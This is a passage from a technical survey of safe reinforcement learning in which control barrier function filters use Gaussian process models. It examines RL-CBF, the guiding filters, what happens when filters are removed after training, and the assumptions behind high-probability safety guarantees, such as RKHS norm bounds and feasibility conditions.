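Both kinds of uncertainty can occur together. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (Leung and Paré, 2025) considers systems whose safe set depends on their stored energy, which a GP learns from data. Errors in the energy function misplace the boundary of the safe set, while errors in the drift make the predicted motion towards it inaccurate. Leung and Paré set an allowed failure probability for each type of error and add the two, so if each is 2.5%, the combined guarantee holds with probability at least 95%. Their filter kept a simulated mass on a spring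 safe with few and noisy observations.

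## Filtering a reinforcement learning agent while the model improves

A reinforcement learning agent needs a filter while it explores, and its exploration produces data that can improve the filter's model. Cheng and colleagues combined filtering and model learning in a method they named RL-CBF. Its agent is model-free and learns a policy from rewards without predicting the dynamics. Only the filter uses a model, which combines the nominal dynamics with a GP for the residual.

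### The RL-CBF loop

Training consists of episodes, each a run of many control steps from a fresh starting state. At every step:

1. The policy draws a proposed action at random from a distribution that depends on the state.
2. The filter solves a quadratic program for the smallest correction that brings the proposal within the tightened constraint and the actuator limits.
3. The system executes the proposal plus the correction.
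4. The computer stores the correction, along with the state, the executed action, the next state and the reward.

When the episode ends, the computer fits the GP to the residuals in the stored transitions, and the learning algorithm updates the policy. The next episode starts with a new policy and a new filter.

The constraint is the discrete-time barrier condition with an error bound subtracted. Let f and g now stand for the nominal one-step model, and let h(x) = pᵀx + q for a fixed vector p and number q. The filter requires

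pᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u + μ(x)) + q − β|p|ᵀσ(x) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) − ε

where |p| contains the absolute values of the entries of p, as in the worst-case bound for vector models. The slack ε carries a huge penalty, on the order of 10¹². It is positive only when no allowed action meets the constraint, in which case the guarantee covers a somewhat larger set.

The GP changes only between episodes, so if the system meets an unexpected disturbance halfway through one, the filter keeps using the old mean and standard deviation until the episode ends. The first episode starts with no data, so safety depends on the nominal model and on a prior standard deviation large enough to cover that model's errors. To limit computation, Cheng and colleagues fit the GP only to about the latest 1,000 data points, so the error bound can widen again in places the policy has stopped visiting.

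### Compensating and guiding

In the simplest design, the executed action at policy iteration k is

u_k = u_k^RL + u_k^CBF

the policy's proposal plus the filter's correction. Cheng and colleagues call this a compensating filter. It keeps the system safe, but the policy that the algorithm updates is not the one that the system deploys. Suppose the policy steers a car towards an obstacle and the filter steers it round. The reward that follows comes from the detour, yet the next update starts from the policy that drives into the obstacle.

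Their alternative, a guiding filter, folds all past corrections into the proposal:

u_k = u_k^RL + (u_0^CBF + … + u_{k−1}^CBF) + u_k^CBF

In the earlier car example, the cruise controller commanded +0.5 m/s², the filter added −1.61, and the car executed −1.11. With a guiding filter, the next proposal in the same state would already include the −1.61. If the policy still output +0.5 and the model had not changed, the filter would make no further correction. Learning then proceeds from the system's actual behaviour.

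One side effect is that corrections from early episodes, when the error bound was wide, stay in the sum after the bound shrinks. The filter changes only actions that fail the constraint, so it cannot remove this extra caution, and the policy has to learn from the reward to offset it.

Computing the sum of past corrections exactly would take a lot of computation, because each correction depended on the policy in use at the time. The computer would have to keep every earlier policy network and solve another quadratic program for each one at every step. Cheng and colleagues instead train a second neural network on the stored corrections to approximate the sum, so the controller needs only two networks and one quadratic program, however long training lasts. Errors in the second network do not weaken the safety guarantee, because the final quadratic program still checks the total action.

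The approximation does give up a guarantee about performance. It applies to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. With the exact sum, the new proposal, before its own correction, satisfies

J(new proposal) ≥ J(previous deployed policy) − 2λγδ/(1 − γ)²

where J is the expected discounted reward, γ is the discount factor, δ limits the change in the policy, and λ is the largest expected advantage, in absolute value, of the new proposal over the old policy at any state. This bound is loose. For γ = 0.99, a common choice, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 19,800, so reward may fall a long way unless the policy changes very little. It also concerns the proposal and not the deployed action, although Cheng and colleagues argue that the two converge as corrections fade. Losing the guarantee is therefore a small price for the saving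 in computation.

A more recent result suggests that guiding is not always necessary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) treats the filter as part of the environment and proves that the agent then converges to the best safe policy. The proof requires an environment with fixed rules and a filter that prevents every violation while restricting the agent as little as possible. RL-CBF does not meet these conditions while it is learning, because its error bound rules out some safe actions and each GP update changes the outcome of a given proposed action. The proof also covers only eventual convergence, while the main argument for guiding is that it speeds up learning.

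### The pendulum and the five cars

Cheng and colleagues tested RL-CBF with TRPO and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which also trains a network to estimate the long-run reward of each action. Both tests were simulations with an affine h and a safe set supplied by the designers.

In the first experiment, the agent had to balance a pendulum upright while keeping it within 1 radian of vertical. The pendulum's true mass and length were both 1, but the nominal model set both to 1.4. With the filter, both algorithms kept the pendulum within the limit throughout training and quickly came close to the best possible reward. Without it, both let the pendulum swing far outside the limit, and they only sometimes found an equally good controller, more slowly. The pendulum drifted to the edge of the safe range under the first filtered policy, and the filter held it there. By the last policy,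 it went straight to the upright position and the filter made no corrections.

This test was easier than one might expect from the 40% figure. Holding the pendulum still at 1 radian takes a torque of about 4.1 N·m. The nominal model's estimate is 8.1 N·m, and the motor can supply 15 N·m. The model's error therefore made the filter push inwards harder than necessary near the edge. A nominal model that was too light and too short would have underestimated the torque, and the filter could have pushed too weakly to keep the pendulum safe.

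The test also violates the theory's assumption that the residual depends only on the state. The effect of torque is proportional to 1/(ml²), so torque had 2.7 times the effect that the nominal model predicted. Part of the residual therefore depended on the action, and a GP that takes only the state as input cannot represent that part.

In the second test, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line. Its reward favoured low fuel use and a gap of at least 3 m, and the filter enforced a minimum gap of 2 m to the cars in front and behind. The nominal model left out drag and described the other drivers inaccurately, and every car's acceleration contained random noise. With the filter, neither TRPO nor DDPG broke the 2 m limit. Without it, almost all trials had collisions, even late in training. TRPO also learned faster and reached a higher reward with the filter. DDPG never found a good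 policy with or without the filter, but the filtered version stayed safe, which shows that safety did not depend on successful learning. The paper's parameters allow accelerations of up to 100 m/s², about ten times gravity and far more than real brakes can produce, so the test is weak evidence of how the filter would perform on real cars.

Cheng and colleagues present the violations as learning curves, without counts or rates. The curves clearly show that the filter prevented violations in these tests, but the reason for the faster learning is less certain, because only the filtered agents had a nominal model and a safe set. The experiments also did not include a purely compensating filter, so they do not show how much guiding contributed.

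### Fitting the model before training

Later methods often fit the model before the agent starts. Zhao, He and Liu (2023) do this in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* so that they can choose where the data come from. They lay a grid over the state space and search at each grid point for an action that turns the system away from danger quickly enough. They record the resulting transitions, fit a GP to them, and refine the grid until the error between grid points is small enough.

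The same data then determine the barrier function, which RL-CBF requires the designer to supply. For a simulated robot arm near a wall, their safety condition amounts to

h = d − d_min + kḋ ≥ 0

where d is the distance to the wall. The constant k determines how much room the arm needs at a given speed of approach. The procedure gave k = 2.54, so an arm closing at 0.1 m/s must have 25 cm to spare. With that value, every state they sampled had a safe action, whereas with k = 0.1 many had none. The predicted bound held in both of the runs shown, each of 2,000 steps, or two seconds of simulated time.

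The grid is the main limitation. The arm has four state variables and needed 2,516 data points. Halving the grid spacing would multiply the number of points by 16, or by 4,096 for a system with twelve state variables. For harder tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, Zhao and colleagues therefore switched to a deep GP, an approximation that scales better but has no proven error bound. They used it to filter proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. Over five random seeds, the filtered agent had nearly 1% as many violations as plain PPO and earned similar rewards. Two algorithms that learn to respect a limit on expected violations still had some violations when the limit was set to zero.

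*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the GP with an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts the change in state as a drift plus a term linear in the action. It fits the ensemble to one million recorded transitions and then keeps it fixed, because learning the model during training can make the policy unstable. TRPO then trains the policy with the filter in place, alongside a network adapted from RL-CBF that learns the filter's past corrections. The tests used three simulated walking and running robots (Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah) with a speed limit, one million training steps and five seeds. CAPSULE broke the limit less often than three competing algorithms on all three robots, but it still broke it sometimes. Narava and colleagues report the violations only as plots. These come from separate evaluation episodes, so they do not show how safe training was.

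The error bound in CAPSULE is weaker than a GP's in two ways. It averages the noise levels that the networks predict but leaves out the disagreement between their predictions, which is the usual sign that a state lies far from the data. The printed formula also subtracts the bound from the predicted state instead of from h, which is cautious only if h rises with every state variable. For a speed limit, h falls as speed rises, so the formula would loosen the constraint.

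Other methods from 2026 change the model or the planner. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* uses random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen waves whose weights can be fitted to large datasets with little computation. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) learns the dynamics and the barrier function together, and its planner discards predicted trajectories that violate the learned barrier.

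The method with the strongest safety record does not learn the dynamics. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) assumes an exact model and first trains a backup policy that steers the system into a small region already proved safe. The filter then allows an action only if the backup policy can still reach that region afterward. The backup action always satisfies this constraint, so the filter always has a solution. In a second phase, the task policy trains with the filter as its last layer. Recovery-based shielding is similar, but it switches to the backup policy instead of making a small correction to the action.

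Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle keeping to a lane and on a quadrotor flying a vertical loop under a ceiling. All 10,000 evaluation episodes on each task were safe. A conventional barrier filter was equally safe but much more conservative. On the quadrotor, the conventional filter's typical position error was 3.71 m because its high-order constraint could adjust only the thrust, not the rotation. The new method's error was 0.59 m. Part of this gain came from the learned backup policy, since the error was 1.34 m with a hand-designed one. They leave extending the method to uncertain dynamics for future work.

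### Removing the filter after training

At the end of the pendulum test, the filter had nothing left to correct. Recent experiments show that a policy usually still needs its filter after the filter has stopped making corrections.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, a separate method despite the similar name, trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles. They compared four kinds of training over 1,000 random test environments:

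| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed after training, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained without it. The barrier reward, which penalizes proposed actions that the filter would have to correct, accounts for almost all of the improvement. Adding the filter to this reward raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which is within sampling error. The filter helped more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion. The success rate was then 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the reward alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which a penalty cannot guarantee.

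*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) found a larger effect with three simulated robots crossing a space with four obstacles. The robots learned with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action and favours the best ones. After training with a filter, they collided in 98.3% of episodes when it was removed.

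They give two reasons. First, the filter maps many proposals to the same safe action. In the car example, requests for 0 and for +5 m/s² both produce −1.11 m/s², so they lead to the same reward, and the agent can't learn from it to prefer the safer request. Second, the filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contain almost no examples of how to get out of one.

Gadipudi and colleagues address each cause separately. Learning only from executed actions cut the collision rate to 8.0%. They then generated artificial near-collision states, computed the filter's output in those states, and trained the policy to imitate it. With both changes, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six settings, though the true rate could still be about 1 in 600. When the same policies controlled sixteen robots instead of three, the robots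 collided in 7.0% of episodes. The barrier reward of Yang and colleagues transferred less well, leaving collisions in 44% of episodes in the setting with three robots and four obstacles.

They also prove a limit on the harm an imperfect imitation can do. If the unfiltered policy violates the barrier condition by at most ν at every step, then h never falls below −ν/α for robots whose velocity is commanded directly. The same relation held for the car on the unmodelled slope, which violated the condition by 0.54 with α = 1 and settled at h = −0.54.

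The quadrotor is an even clearer example. It had to follow a loop that rose to 3.5 m under a 3 m ceiling, and its reward depended only on following the loop. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from their best policy, the quadrotor went through the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by an average of 0.49 m, almost exactly as far as the loop rose above it. In training, the policy had learned to follow the loop and rely on the filter to keep the quadrotor below the ceiling.

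Training with the filter is still worthwhile if the filter stays on. Yun and colleagues also tested the unfiltered policy from which that training had started, adding the filter only at the end. The filtered policy was safe in every episode, but training with the filter reduced tracking errors by a further 41 to 45%. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections.

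In these removal tests, the filter's model was given in advance and did not change during training. RL-CBF comes closest to imitating a filter whose model changes, since its second network copies past corrections. But it copies them only at states the filtered system has visited, so it has the same shortage of near-collision data. Some of those corrections also come from earlier, less accurate versions of the GP. Cheng and colleagues keep the filter in the final controller.

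## What the high-probability guarantee assumes

When a filter stays on for good, safety depends on the theorem behind it. The usual theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, prove a typical version. Theorems of this kind need five things to be true:

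- h is a valid CBF for the true, unknown system.
- The error bound holds at every state and action at once.
- Some allowed action always satisfies the tightened constraint.
- The noise, the smoothness of the dynamics and their constancy over time are as the proof assumes.
- The constraint holds between one control update and the next.

The probability δ covers only the chance that noise in the data produces a misleading regression result. The theorem assumes that all its other premises are true. An engineer who sets δ to 1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that one of those premises is false can therefore be only about 89% confident that the guarantee holds (0.9 × 0.99), not 99%.

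### One state, all states, one trajectory

The GP's two-standard-deviation band is a pointwise bound, meaning that its 95% confidence applies to one state chosen in advance. A uniform bound holds at all states at once with the stated probability, which is much harder to achieve. Among random functions that fit the data, about one in twenty lies outside the band at any given state, but different functions lie outside at different states, so far fewer than 95% stay inside everywhere. If a region contains 20 states with independent errors, the chance that the band covers all of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For 100 such states, it is 0.6%.

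Safety strictly requires the bound to hold only at the states and actions along the system's actual trajectory. But nobody knows that trajectory in advance, and it depends on the model's errors, because the filter passes actions that the model predicts to be safe and so tends to let through those whose safety the model overestimates. Proofs avoid this problem by using a uniform bound, which covers every trajectory in the region. If the model changes while the system runs, the bound must also hold for every successive data set. The bound that Castañeda and colleagues use meets this requirement.

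The RL-CBF guarantee fails this test. Cheng and colleagues' lemma states that if the quadratic program has a solution without slack at every state in the safe set, the set is forward invariant with 95% probability. In the proof, they insert the interval for one state into the barrier condition and draw a conclusion about all states and all times. A multiplier of 2 only supports a claim about one control step from a state chosen beforehand. Over 100 steps, the 5% failure chances add up to 500%, so no guarantee remains.

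The true failure rate is probably much lower than this suggests, because errors at neighbouring states are nearly equal, about half of the large errors are in the harmless direction, and errors matter most near the boundary. These reasons don't give an estimate of the rate. The lemma is sound if its δ refers to a uniform bound that covers every model the filter uses, which generally requires a multiplier larger than 2.

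In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues measured how often a multiplier of 2 fails. They generated 100 random functions, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each function, and fitted a GP to each data set using the same kernel and length-scale that had produced the functions. On average, the true function left the band at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate varied widely.

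They also ran SafeOpt, an algorithm designed to tune a system's parameters while avoiding unsafe settings, 10,000 times on one function with the same multiplier. It tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. This rate does not apply to barrier filters, because SafeOpt is not one and deliberately samples uncertain settings near the edge of the region it classifies as safe. But SafeOpt relies on the same mean-minus-βσ bound, and it failed here even though the kernel was correct.

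### A bound that holds everywhere

Finitely many measurements cannot limit a function that may do anything between them, so a uniform bound has to assume some smoothness. The usual assumption is that the function belongs to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the GP's kernel and that its norm in that space is at most a known number B. Capone and colleagues learn n components of the dynamics separately. With the same constants for each, their multiplier is

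β = B + σ√(2(γ + 1 + log(n/δ)))

σ is the noise level of the measurements, not the GP's standard deviation. Dividing δ by n splits the failure probability evenly among the components. The formula comes from *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017).

The RKHS consists of weighted sums of kernel "bumps" centred at different inputs, together with the limits of such sums. For f = Σᵢ aᵢ k(·, xᵢ), the norm is given by

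‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. Two opposite bumps centred one length-scale apart, scaled so that their sum ranges from −1 to 1, have a norm of about 1.6. Functions of the same height that oscillate faster have much larger norms. B therefore limits both the size of the function and how quickly it varies relative to the kernel's length-scale.

The information gain γ is the most that N measurements could reveal about the function, wherever they are taken. It is the maximum of ½ log det(I + K/σ²), where K is the matrix of kernel values at the measured points. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation σ of 0.1, one measurement gives 1.63, and repeating it at the same point adds only 0.34. Finding the exact maximum is very hard in general, but Jagtap and colleagues note that a greedy search approximates it. For the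 squared exponential kernel, γ grows only as a power of log N, although the power rises with the number of input dimensions.

With noise of 0.1, γ = 20, two components and δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 × √(2 × 26.3), or about 0.73. β is then about 2.7 if B is 2, and about 10.7 if B is 10. In the car example, where the slope's estimated effect was 0.3 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.05, a β of 2.7 limits the acceleration to −1.55 m/s² and a β of 10.7 limits it to −1.95 m/s². The choice of δ affects the result far less than the choice of B, since making δ a hundred times smaller would add less than 0.1 to β.

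According to Fiedler and colleagues, the formula with the small noise term requires the GP to use a nominal noise variance of at least 1, whatever the real noise is. Capone and colleagues put the real variance into the GP, which would be 0.01 in this example. A related bound from Fiedler and colleagues covers that case, but it divides σ by the square root of the nominal variance. With the same γ, β then becomes about 9.1 for B = 2 and 17.1 for B = 10.

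Older formulas are much looser. Castañeda and colleagues, like Jagtap and colleagues, use

β = √(2B² + 300γ log³((N + 1)/δ))

With the same γ, 100 measurements and a δ of 0.005 for each component, this gives about 2,400. The car would then have to brake at over 120 m/s². Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that had used the theoretical multiplier. Programmers had instead used constants such as 2, 3 or 4, so the guarantee no longer holds.

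### Nobody measures B

B cannot be measured with a sensor or read from a data sheet. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, know of no way to derive an upper bound on it from ordinary engineering knowledge, and they found that SafeOpt caused significant safety violations when the bound was too low. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) gives a worked example with a function constructed to have a norm of 2 and sets the bound to 3, which is possible only when the function is already known. Jagtap and colleagues assume only that the norm is finite, but their formula for β uses its value.

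Some recent methods estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this for safe parameter tuning, because a guess that is too high makes the algorithm overcautious and one that is too low may make it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting tuning algorithm is safe with high probability. However, a function fitted to data tends to have a smaller norm than the true function. A residual that looks flat at every tested speed may rise steeply at an untested one. It is much harder to confirm from data that a chosen B is large enough than to discover that it is too small.

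Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing B with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the function can change, and a hard limit on the noise. Both have physical units. Suppose a measurement at 20 m/s gives a residual acceleration of 0.3 m/s², accurate to within 0.1 m/s², and the residual changes by at most 0.02 m/s² for each metre per second of speed. At 30 m/s the residual must then lie between 0 and 0.6 m/s². An engineer might justify such a limit from physics or a detailed simulation. Estimating it by experiment is circular, because the experiments would already have to be safe.

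### What a Bayesian bound asserts

The RKHS bound is frequentist, meaning it treats the dynamics as fixed and only the measurement noise as random. If one repeated data collection many times on the same robot, the bound would fail somewhere in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. Chowdhury and Gopalan stress that the GP prior only helps in designing the algorithm and that the true function need not be a draw from it.

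A Bayesian credible bound treats the data as fixed and the dynamics as random. When functions drawn from the prior are weighted by how well they fit the data, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the weight lies within the bound. This requires no B, but the prior has to be right. For a robot whose dynamics are unusual under the prior, a 99% credible bound could fail in every repetition. *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees* (2021) points out that a GP's posterior therefore cannot serve directly as the uncertainty set that robust control requires.

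An engineer cannot assume, as a precaution, both that the unknown dynamics are drawn from a Gaussian process (GP) and that they have a bounded norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the GP's kernel. If the kernel is squared exponential, a function drawn from the GP has an infinite RKHS norm with probability 1.

Credible bounds can also hold uniformly, meaning at all states at once. For 100 states, raising the multiplier on the standard deviation from 1.96 to 3.48 gives at least 95% joint coverage, regardless of how the errors are correlated. A smoothness argument can then extend the bounds to the states in between. Leung and Paré extend their pointwise bounds this way, so their guarantee is a probability over models given the data.

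### Noise, smoothness and change over time

Capone and colleagues assume that the noise is independent between measurements and sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. An engineer can test this fairly well by recording a sensor while the true value is known. But the assumption applies to measurements of ẋ, which many systems have to compute from successive states. If a speed sensor has independent errors of 0.01 m/s and takes a reading every 0.01 s, the computed acceleration has an error of about 1.4 m/s². Consecutive acceleration errors also have a correlation of −0.5, because they share a speed reading. Averaging over a longer interval reduces the noise but makes it less clear which state the measurement belongs to.

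Membership of the RKHS is harder to check. Functions in the squared exponential kernel's RKHS are continuous, so the space excludes the jolt when a foot hits the ground and dry friction that reverses abruptly when a joint changes direction. It also excludes nonzero constant functions. The steady slope in the car example, which adds 0.3 m/s² at every speed, therefore has no finite B in this RKHS unless the designer adds a constant term to the kernel. Fiedler and colleagues note that, even within one kernel family, a function can belong to the RKHS for one length-scale but not another, and practitioners usually fit the length-scale to the same data.

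The proofs also assume that f and g do not change. A worn tyre, a draining battery or a new payload breaks this assumption, and the model's uncertainty estimates can then be too low because they rely on measurements of the old dynamics. Monitoring recent prediction errors can reveal such a change, but only after it has begun. Fitting the GP to the latest 1,000 points, as Cheng and colleagues do, limits how long outdated data stay in the model, but does not restore the guarantee while they remain.

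### A solution at every state, and between updates

A solver can check whether some action satisfies the tightened constraint at the current state. Checking this in advance for every state the system might reach is much harder, and the error bound changes with the data. Leung and Paré assume that a solution always exists. If the slack in RL-CBF never exceeds ε, the lemma's guarantee applies to the larger set h ≥ −ε/η, so with η = 0.1, a slack of 0.05 can let h fall to −0.5. Castañeda et al. and Capone et al. instead collect data in time to keep or regain a solution, which requires further assumptions.

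Even a filter that always has a solution checks the constraint only when it updates. When the car starts with a 40 m gap and brakes at 1.11 m/s², it meets the condition ḣ + h ≥ 0 with equality. If the filter holds that action, the left-hand side falls at about 2.9 per second, reaching −0.29 after 0.1 s and −0.03 after 0.01 s. The car is still safe because h is about 3.6, but the continuous-time proof no longer applies. Adding a margin like the ζ of Khojasteh and colleagues fixes this. The size of the margin depends on how fast the state can change, which engineers can often bound, so this is the easiest of the five premises to check.

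Proofs can still demand extreme sampling rates. The theorem by Capone and colleagues covers a system that starts with no data and explores whenever the filter has no solution. It limits the number of exploratory measurements to roughly

N = 32β²L_h² Σγᵢ / (ε² log(1 + σ⁻²))

Here L_h is the largest slope of h, and ε is now the margin by which the best action satisfies the true barrier condition. All N measurements must fit into the time before the system could use up that margin. (The printed inequality for the sampling time points the other way, but their explanation calls for frequent sampling.)

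If the car has β = 2.7, γ = 20 for each component, ε = 0.5 and a state that moves at up to 10 units per second, then N is about 35,000 and the measurements must be less than a microsecond apart. The actual requirement would be even stricter, because γ would grow beyond 20 with so much data. The theorem shows that a sufficiently fast sampling rate exists, but it doesn't help in choosing the rate for a real controller.

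### Whether h is valid for the true system

The guarantee also assumes that h is a valid CBF for the true system. Castañeda and colleagues make this assumption, but in their simulations they design h with the nominal model. They argue this is reasonable for systems whose relative degree is known and whose nonlinearities a controller could cancel, because barrier functions tolerate some model error.

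With unlimited actions, the assumption is mild because, if L_g h is not zero, a large enough action in the right direction can overcome any error in the drift. With limited actions, model errors can reduce the range of closing speeds for which h is valid. For example, the nominal model might give the car a maximum braking deceleration of 6 m/s². At the boundary of the headway rule, 1.8 times the deceleration must at least equal the closing speed, so h = D − 1.8v appears valid for closing speeds of up to 10.8 m/s. If the car is overloaded, so that its brakes have 80% of their nominal effect, and is driving down the 3% slope, its maximum deceleration is 0.8 × 6 − 0.3 = 4.5 m/s², and h is valid only up to 8.1 m/s.

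Even with a perfect GP, no action would satisfy the filter's constraint at a closing speed of 10 m/s, in a state that h classifies as safe. To fix this, the designer has to shrink the safe set, and how much to shrink it depends on the dynamics that the GP was supposed to learn.

Jagtap and colleagues choose h after learning, so they need not assume separately that it is valid. Any function their search finds is valid for the true system whenever the error bound holds, and the search uses a finite list of actions that respects the actuator limits. However, their condition is the older, stricter one that never lets the system move closer to the boundary, and the error bound still depends on the RKHS norm.

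### Learning h and the dynamics together

*Set Learning for Black-Box Systems via Dual Gaussian Process Control Barrier Functions*, a student project report by Mesbahi and Pasumarti, goes further by learning h while the system runs. One GP models the residual and another models h. The filter treats a state as safe only if the mean of h minus a multiple of its standard deviation is non-negative. It also tightens the barrier condition to account for uncertainty in the drift.

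A GP for h needs training values, but no sensor measures h, so Mesbahi and Pasumarti compute the values with a hand-written formula. In their main test, a simulated mass must stay between two walls in wind, and the true safe set shrinks as the mass moves faster. The formula gives lower values to states close to a wall, and lower still if the mass is also moving fast. It therefore already includes the effect of speed that the GP is supposed to learn.

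The learned filter kept the mass safe in all eight test episodes, while a fixed barrier that ignored speed did so in five. Eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate of about 30%. In a second test, an agent on a 15 × 15 grid expanded its certified safe region from 87 to 167 cells over ten episodes but had five collisions, four of them in the first five episodes. Mesbahi and Pasumarti state that they have no safety guarantee for the combined learning loop. A positive learned value indicates that a state resembles ones with high scores, which does not establish that any action can keep it safe.

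Leung and Paré give a theorem for the case where both h and the drift are uncertain. They replace h with its lowest value for any stored energy within the credible bound, and the filter then tightens the barrier condition for the worst drift in a separate credible set. The sum of the two failure probabilities is an upper bound on the probability that either failure occurs, whether or not the failures are related.

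A test of the theorem used a simulated mass on a spring and trained a new model from 20 noisy observations in each trial. Violations became more frequent as the allowed failure probabilities increased, and less frequent with more data. The observed violation rate depended more on the probability assigned to the energy than on the one assigned to the drift, so in this example locating the boundary correctly mattered more than predicting the motion towards it. The observed rates matched the predicted bound less closely when the allowed failure probabilities were small, which is a weakness in a method meant for high confidence.

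Leung and Paré's theorem assumes that the designer knows how the parts of the system connect, how they lose energy and how the action enters the dynamics. The designer learns only the energy function from data. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an overloaded car with weak brakes, because the model's error is in the effect of the action.

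## When no action satisfies the tightened constraint

A tightened constraint protects the system only if some action satisfies it. A wide error bound can rule out every action, including one that would have kept the system safe. This risk is greatest early in learning, when the model has little data, and near the boundary of the safe set, where the filter has to intervene.

Suppose that only the car's brakes are uncertain. The car is again travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a lead car doing 14 m/s. Let s be the braking command, so that the car decelerates at bs for some unknown gain b. With h = 4 and α(h) = h, the true barrier condition is −6 + 1.8bs ≥ −4. If the data give b a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of σ, and the multiplier is 2, the lowest plausible gain is 0.9 − 2σ. The tightened constraint is then

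−2 + (1.62 − 3.6σ)s ≥ 0

At σ = 0.2, the car must brake with s ≥ 2.22 m/s². At σ = 0.4, the requirement rises to 11.1 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. At σ = 0.5, the coefficient of s is −0.18, so harder braking makes the left-hand side smaller and no command satisfies the constraint. If b really is 0.9, a command of 1.23 m/s² would have been enough.

The plausible gains at σ = 0.5 run from −0.1 to 1.9, and a negative gain would mean that braking speeds the car up. Uncertainty about the drift cannot by itself make the tightened constraint impossible to satisfy, because it does not grow with the braking command.

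### The feasibility conditions

Castañeda and colleagues work out exactly when the tightened constraint has a solution, assuming no limits on the action. Let w be the model's estimate of L_g h, with one entry for each component of the action, and let Σ_g be the covariance of those entries. Moving the action in a direction d changes ḣ at an estimated rate of wd, with an error bound of β√(dᵀΣ_g d). If wd is larger than this bound for some d, a big enough step in that direction satisfies the constraint.

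To test all directions at once, they compute the matrix

F = β²Σ_g − wᵀw

and its smallest eigenvalue, λ. Such a direction exists exactly when λ is negative, and the corresponding eigenvector is one. Subtracting wᵀw can make at most one eigenvalue negative. For the car, λ = (3.6σ)² − 1.62², which is −2.1 at σ = 0.2 and +0.6 at σ = 0.5. It changes sign at σ = 0.45, where the error bound on the gain equals its mean.

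A combination of actions can reach the required multiplier even if no single action does. If the multiplier is 2, and braking and steering each have an estimated effect of 1.5 standard deviations with independent errors, neither is enough alone, but the best combination has an effect of √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12 standard deviations.

A negative λ is sufficient for a solution to exist but not necessary, because the constraint may also hold with little or no action. At a gap of 46 m the car has h = 10, and doing nothing is acceptable however well the brakes work. With σ = 0.5, the filter would allow any command between accelerating at 1.2 m/s² and braking at 22 m/s². But if the car holds its speed, the gap shrinks to 42 m in two thirds of a second, and from then on no command satisfies the constraint. Castañeda and colleagues therefore treat a positive λ as a warning even while the filter still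 has a solution.

The complete condition has two parts. Let a be the vector (L̂_f h + α(h), w), where L̂_f h is the estimated drift term, and let Σ be the covariance of all its uncertain entries. The first requirement, aΣ⁻¹aᵀ ≥ β², ensures that the barrier expression can be at least β standard deviations from zero, but not that it can be that far on the positive side. The second requirement ensures the correct sign and is met whenever λ is negative. If λ is positive, the candidate actions form an ellipse, and the estimated barrier expression must be non-negative at the ellipse's centre. A similar inequality covers λ = 0. For the car at 40 m with σ = 0.5, the second requirement fails.

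Actuator limits make the test stricter. If the braking command cannot exceed 6 m/s², the car's constraint has a solution only up to σ = 0.36, although λ stays negative up to σ = 0.45.

Several constraints can also conflict, even with a perfect model. Yago Nieto and Colombo simulated three quadrotors on crossing paths, with a required separation of 0.8 m and a filter that could adjust only their thrusts. After 4.53 seconds, when the quadrotors were still 1.67 m apart, no permitted combination of thrusts satisfied all three constraints, although the thrusts still affected the separation of every pair. More data would not have helped, because the filter's model had no error. Yago Nieto and Colombo detect such conflicts by computing the largest margin by which one set of thrusts can satisfy every constraint at once. A solution exists exactly when this margin is non-negative, and here it was −2.8.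 A second filter that could also use the torques completed the manoeuvre with a minimum separation of 0.82 m, but its safety theorem still assumes that a solution exists at all times.

### Relaxing the constraint with slack

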